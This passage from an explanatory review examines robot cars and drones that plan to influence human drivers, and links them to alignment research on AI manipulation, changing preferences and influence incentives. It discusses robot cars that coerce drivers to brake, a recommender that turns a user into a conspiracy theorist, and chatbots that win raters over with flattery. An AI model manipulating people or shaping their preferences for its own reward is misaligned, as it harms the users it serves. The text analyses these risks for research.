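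This drone spent less time reversing than the Stackelberg drone (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the Stackelberg drone, but the increase in its reversing time between the first eight and last eight encounters was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The evidence that influence wears off is therefore weaker here than in the driving study.

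Apart from the term for uncertainty, the drone's reward depended only on its own forward speed and on avoiding collisions. The experiment therefore comes closer than the driving studies to testing whether a robot can influence real people in ways that serve its own goal. It also used a physical robot, while the driving studies all used simulators. But Sagheb and colleagues did not include a drone that treated people as moving obstacles, so the experiment can't show how much a robot gains by planning to influence people.

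In the test of the full framework, 20 people drove alongside a simulated robot car on a highway and at an intersection. Each person had 30 encounters with each of three planners in each setting, or 180 in all. The planners were the Stackelberg planner, the adaptive planner, and a version of the Stackelberg planner with random noise added to its controls. This last version tested whether unpredictability alone was enough to preserve the car's influence on drivers.

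All three planners influenced people at first, but only the adaptive planner still did at the end. Drivers made less progress with it than with either of the others in both settings (p < 0.001). It also had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, and about as many as the noisy planner on the highway. The comparison with the noisy planner suggests that random variation in steering and speed isn't enough to keep influencing drivers, and that the adaptive planner benefited from modeling how drivers change. The statistical tests use individual drives as data points, as the 2016 analysis did, so their results also apply more to these 20 people than to drivers in general.

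Participants rated the adaptive car as harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more because of it. Sagheb and colleagues regard this as consistent with their account, since a driver who can anticipate a maneuver can plan around it. The result is awkward for the original project, because Sadigh and colleagues had offered their planner as a way to make cars more communicative, and people found the planner that kept its influence longest the hardest to predict.

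## What the model says about AI systems that shape human behavior

### Who cites the paper

In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) cite the 2016 paper for what they call a common approach to influencing people, in which designers model a person's reward and then choose robot actions that steer the person toward a desired behavior in the near future. Their own robots steer people toward moments when the person's next action will reveal their goal. This is closer to the companion paper on probing drivers. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues use that paper's method as a baseline and outperform it in a cooking task.

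Sagheb and colleagues treat the 2016 planner as a special case of their own framework. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues treat it as a selfish planner to improve on. In *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (2020), Melman, Beckers and Abbink mention it in one sentence as an example of nudging between vehicles.

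Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want, have also studied how those systems influence people, including in Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Neither paper cites the 2016 car paper, although Dragan co-wrote the second. Both cite later work she co-wrote on training AI systems to influence people. Two papers are too few to show how often alignment researchers cite the car paper, but the concepts in these two fit the car model closely.

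Sadigh described a broader aim in an overview of this research for a 2019 National Academy of Engineering symposium. The long-term goal is a theory of how automation and robots affect people's decisions, which designers could also use to shape those effects. Sadigh also described cars that influence drivers "positively" and toward safer outcomes. Whether the influence is positive depends on the reward function that engineers give the robot car, because nothing in the planning equations requires it to be.

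### The merge as a causal diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a chart of what affects what in an AI system's situation. It has a decision node for what the system chooses, a utility node for what it maximizes, and structure nodes for the other important variables. Neither alignment paper draws the 2016 model this way, but the definitions apply to it directly. The decision is the robot car's plan, u_R, the utility is its reward, R_R, and the human driver's actions, u_H, lie between them:

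u_R → u_H → R_R.

Another arrow runs directly from u_R to R_R, because the robot car's own movements also affect its reward. The starting state x affects all three. The driver responds to the plan according to her reward function, R_H, which the robot car cannot change.

An AI system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if that thing lies on a causal path from the system's decision to its reward. Carroll and colleagues (2023) take this definition from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. In the merge, the robot car's decision affects what the driver does because she responds to the car. What she does affects the car's reward whenever the reward depends on her behavior, as it does if collisions are penalized. A robot car rewarded only for reaching its lane without a crash therefore has an incentive to control her speed, even though its reward function has no term for influencing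 anyone.

The planner's gradient has the same structure. Its influence term, (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R), multiplies the strength of the second arrow by that of the first, so it is zero if either is zero. Sagheb and colleagues likewise say that a robot can influence a person only if its performance depends on what the person does and the person is willing to respond to it.

The diagram shows that an incentive exists but not how strong it is. If the robot car's penalty for closeness is bell-shaped, it never reaches zero, so even a driver half a kilometer away lies on a path to the reward, though the robot car would gain almost nothing by controlling her speed. A system also might not act on an incentive it has. Carroll and colleagues (2023) list local optima among the reasons, and the 2016 planner can settle on merging behind a driver when merging ahead would earn more.

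Engineers can hide an incentive by having the system plan with a causal model that omits an arrow. The planners that treated drivers as moving obstacles omitted the arrow from u_R to u_H in their forecasts. Sadigh and colleagues restored that arrow to make robot cars more capable, while Carroll and colleagues (2023) discuss omitting such arrows as a way to make AI systems safer.

A planner that ignores how drivers respond to the robot car misses chances to merge, but the car still influences those drivers. Sagheb and colleagues note that a robot car that always yields may lead people to drive aggressively around it. Such a car influences drivers even though its planner never chooses a maneuver for that purpose.

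### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Whether the robot car manipulates the driver depends on the definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that existing definitions draw on four concepts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Suppose, as in the merge table, that the robot car merges ahead of the driver because its planner predicts that she will brake. The causal diagram has already shown that the incentive is present.

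The car in the model also intends to influence drivers, in the limited sense that Carroll and colleagues use. They say a system intends a behavior if it can be understood as planning how that behavior will affect some objective. They add that meeting this definition does not show whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what it does.

Ashton, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, has a more detailed test with four conditions. The system must have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause the result, and benefit from it. The robot car meets all four conditions. It could have merged behind the driver, it can measure her speed, its planner predicts that merging ahead will make her brake, and her braking raises R_R. Engineers can read the prediction and the benefit off the 2016 planner's equations, but these conditions are hard to check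 in a language model because its model of the world is implicit.

The human driver's braking is a means to the merge, not just a side effect, because the planner would merge behind her if it predicted that she would hold her speed. In the 2016 slowing test, by contrast, the human driver's lower speed was itself part of the robot car's goal.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. The driver in the model knows the robot car's plan, but not necessarily the purpose behind it. The model doesn't represent what she believes about the robot car's reward, or whether she realizes that a computer is driving. Bansal and colleagues, for example, did not tell participants in their user study that the other car was autonomous.

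Carroll and colleagues (2023) distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which a person knows about and agrees to, and from coercion, which she knows about but doesn't agree to. They describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice and relying on her to make it rationally. The merge fits this description well, because once the robot car is committed to merging ahead, the driver's only acceptable choice is to ease off, and the planner's prediction depends on her understanding this.

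The 2016 model represents trickery poorly because its human driver has no false beliefs about the robot car's plan and no weaknesses in her reasoning for the car to exploit. Real drivers have both, and the later methods for maintaining influence partly depend on people being unable to predict the robot.

Carroll and colleagues (2023) cite a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. In the merge table, the driver loses one point when the car merges ahead of her, so by this definition the merge harms her. But if another human driver would otherwise have taken the same gap, the merge may have left her no worse off.

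The calculation also treats R_H as a measure of the human driver's welfare, although it is only an estimate from recorded driving. Even if the estimate is right, the model can only calculate the size of the driver's loss. Somebody still has to choose the right comparison and decide how large a loss is acceptable, since drivers impose small delays on each other all the time and few people would call every merge a harm.

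Covert influence can also benefit a person. Melman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which drivers began to speed when a system helped them steer. The researchers reduced the help above the speed limit, which led drivers to settle near the limit without realizing it.

Sagheb and colleagues define influence more simply, using a baseline policy for each agent. The robot's new policy must have a higher expected total reward than its baseline, and the person must depart from her baseline policy when interacting with the robot. If the robot car's baseline is to merge behind the human driver, merging ahead meets both conditions, because the car's reward rises and the driver slows down.

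This definition covers influence whether or not it is covert or harmful. Sagheb and colleagues call influence intentional change, but neither condition requires intent. The change in the person also doesn't have to be what raises the robot's reward. If a robot car starts taking corners more efficiently and a driver behind it hangs back out of curiosity, both conditions hold, even if her hanging back doesn't increase the robot car's reward. An instrumental control incentive is stricter, because it requires the robot car to be able to affect its reward through her actions.

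### When preferences can change

The 2016 model is limited as a guide to other AI systems mainly because it fixes the driver's reward function, so the robot car can change what the driver does but not what she wants. The experiments on repeated encounters don't necessarily show a change in what people want either. Participants earned points for making progress throughout, so they may have kept the same goal and found a better way to reach it.

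Recommender systems and chatbots can change people's preferences as well as their actions. Carroll and colleagues (2024) model this with a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP replaces the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ. Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule is

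T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

which gives the probability of the next state and the next θ after the AI system takes action a_t. One action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it.

The 2016 model treats the driver like the person in a DR-MDP where θ has only one possible value, so her reward function cannot change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's changing reward functions an AI system should serve, whereas the 2016 robot car maximizes its own reward and uses the driver's reward function only to predict her actions.

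In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He initially dislikes this, and the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

This is positive when H is at least 3, so a system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead.

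Whether the system has served Bob depends on which of his reward functions is used to evaluate it. Never showing him conspiracy theories is best under his original reward function, while always showing them is best under his later one. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The driver's loss of one point in the merge is at least measured on a single scale. More data about Bob's preferences would not resolve the disagreement between his reward functions, because the system already has exact knowledge of both.

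Using Bob's original preferences does not fully solve the problem, because it can lock people into whatever they wanted when the system learned their preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep him one. It can also make someone miserable by serving a former ambition. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

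Judging everything by a person's final preferences is riskier still, because the system can first change those preferences so that they favor what it does. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare this to training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so flattery or a falsely confident tone can raise the score.

They compare eight objectives in all, and each one either permits undesirable influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious requires that every reward function the person could come to have rates the system's behavior at least as highly as inaction:

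EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is expected total reward judged by R_θ, π is the system's policy, and π_noop is a policy of doing nothing. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. A similar rule would also be strict on the road. If merging behind counts as inaction in the merge table, the rule forbids merging ahead because the driver loses a point, even though her preferences never change.

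Carroll and colleagues (2024) also define influence relative to inaction: a policy influences a person's reward function if it changes how that function is likely to develop. By this definition, the 2016 robot car never influences the driver's reward function, even when it makes her brake hard.

The inaction baseline is hard to establish for a system people use every day. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including interaction with AI. If so, there may be no clear answer to what a regular user would have wanted without the system.

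A short planning period offers some protection, because a robot car that plans less than a second ahead can't choose a maneuver for its effect on a driver's habits next month. But it doesn't prevent all harmful influence, since some of it benefits the system immediately. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's engagement now and damages trust later, so a recommender system that plans further ahead may avoid it. Sagheb and colleagues' adaptive planner does plan across encounters. They point out that a DR-MDP still assumes fixed rules for how a person changes, whereas in their own framework those rules can change too.

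### Whose reward the influence serves

Robots that work around people can't avoid influencing them, and some useful systems exist to do so. Sagheb and colleagues argue that robots often can't coordinate with people without influencing them. Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that chooses the order of a student's math exercises, which would be useless if it didn't change what the student believed. They object to the stricter view that all intentional influence is manipulation, because people can ask for influence and knowingly consent to it.

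Critics of the 2016 approach object that it gives the human driver's interests no weight of their own. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners based on game theory are making robot cars more aggressive, and proposes adding courtesy to what the planners optimize. Bansal and colleagues argue that the 2016 method works when engineers write the desired human behavior into the robot car's reward, but can produce selfish driving when the reward covers only the car's own goals.

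Their alternative maximizes a collective reward,

R_J = αR_R + (1 − α)R_H,

where α is a selfishness factor between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only the robot car's reward counts, and at α = 0 only the human's. In the merge table, merging ahead instead of behind gains the robot car one point and costs the driver one. The robot car therefore merges ahead if α is above 0.5 and behind if it is below. Its incentive to influence her remains, because her actions still affect R_J, but it now has less to gain from influence that costs her more than it earns the robot car.

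Bansal and colleagues tested six values of α with 19 licensed drivers. In a simulator, each person and a robot car started side by side and had to swap lanes before the road ended. The human drivers finished merging sooner at α = 0.6 than at α = 1 (p < 0.05), and the robot car did at least as well on its own goal. It failed to reach its lane in 2.1% of trials at α = 0.6 and 6.7% at α = 1, but these percentages probably represent only about one and four failures, respectively.

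When the robot car was fully unselfish (α = 0), it failed in 52.2% of trials because its reward did not favor its own target lane. It wandered between lanes, and participants rated it the least considerate of all.

The study by Bansal and colleagues is weaker evidence against the 2016 planner than it first appears, because they didn't run that planner. Theirs predicts that the human will also maximize R_J, so changing α changes both the robot car's goal and its forecast of her driving. At α = 1, it predicts that she will pursue only the robot car's goal, which Bansal and colleagues think is why the selfish car performed poorly. The 2016 planner models her as having her own goal. Bansal and colleagues argue that the two methods coincide in their task, since her actions affect the robot car's reward only through collisions.

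A collective reward also requires a common scale. Bansal and colleagues gave both agents a reward of the same form, which made the two easy to add. There is no obvious way to convert between the scale of a reward function learned from someone's driving and the scale of one that engineers wrote for a robot car, and no value of α can be a fair balance until somebody chooses a conversion.

Engineers can also use this influence to improve traffic as a whole. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) first work out which arrangement of vehicles uses a road most efficiently, then design rewards that lead robot cars to move human drivers into it. Each robot car considers its influence on one driver and treats the other vehicles' actions as fixed. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing the robot car's reward can "implicitly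 manipulate" that driver. She may benefit from smoother traffic, but the method doesn't ensure that she gains more than she loses by moving.

In Sadigh's overview, some of the burden falls on the users of autonomous cars instead. If some of them accept longer routes, perhaps in return for a lower price, the direct roads become less congested. In simulations, average travel time in the best outcome with altruistic cars was a quarter of that in the worst outcome when everyone chose selfishly. Comparing the best case with the worst makes the benefit look as large as possible.

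Influence can also benefit the driver. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated robot car first tests how fast a driver wants to go. If she wants to go fast, it heads for the widest gap in the inner lane and slows down in front of her until she moves over. This helps her if the robot car has judged her wishes correctly. But she hasn't agreed to be blocked. Under Carroll and colleagues' (2023) distinction, influence that a person notices and doesn't agree to is coercion, even when that person gains from it.
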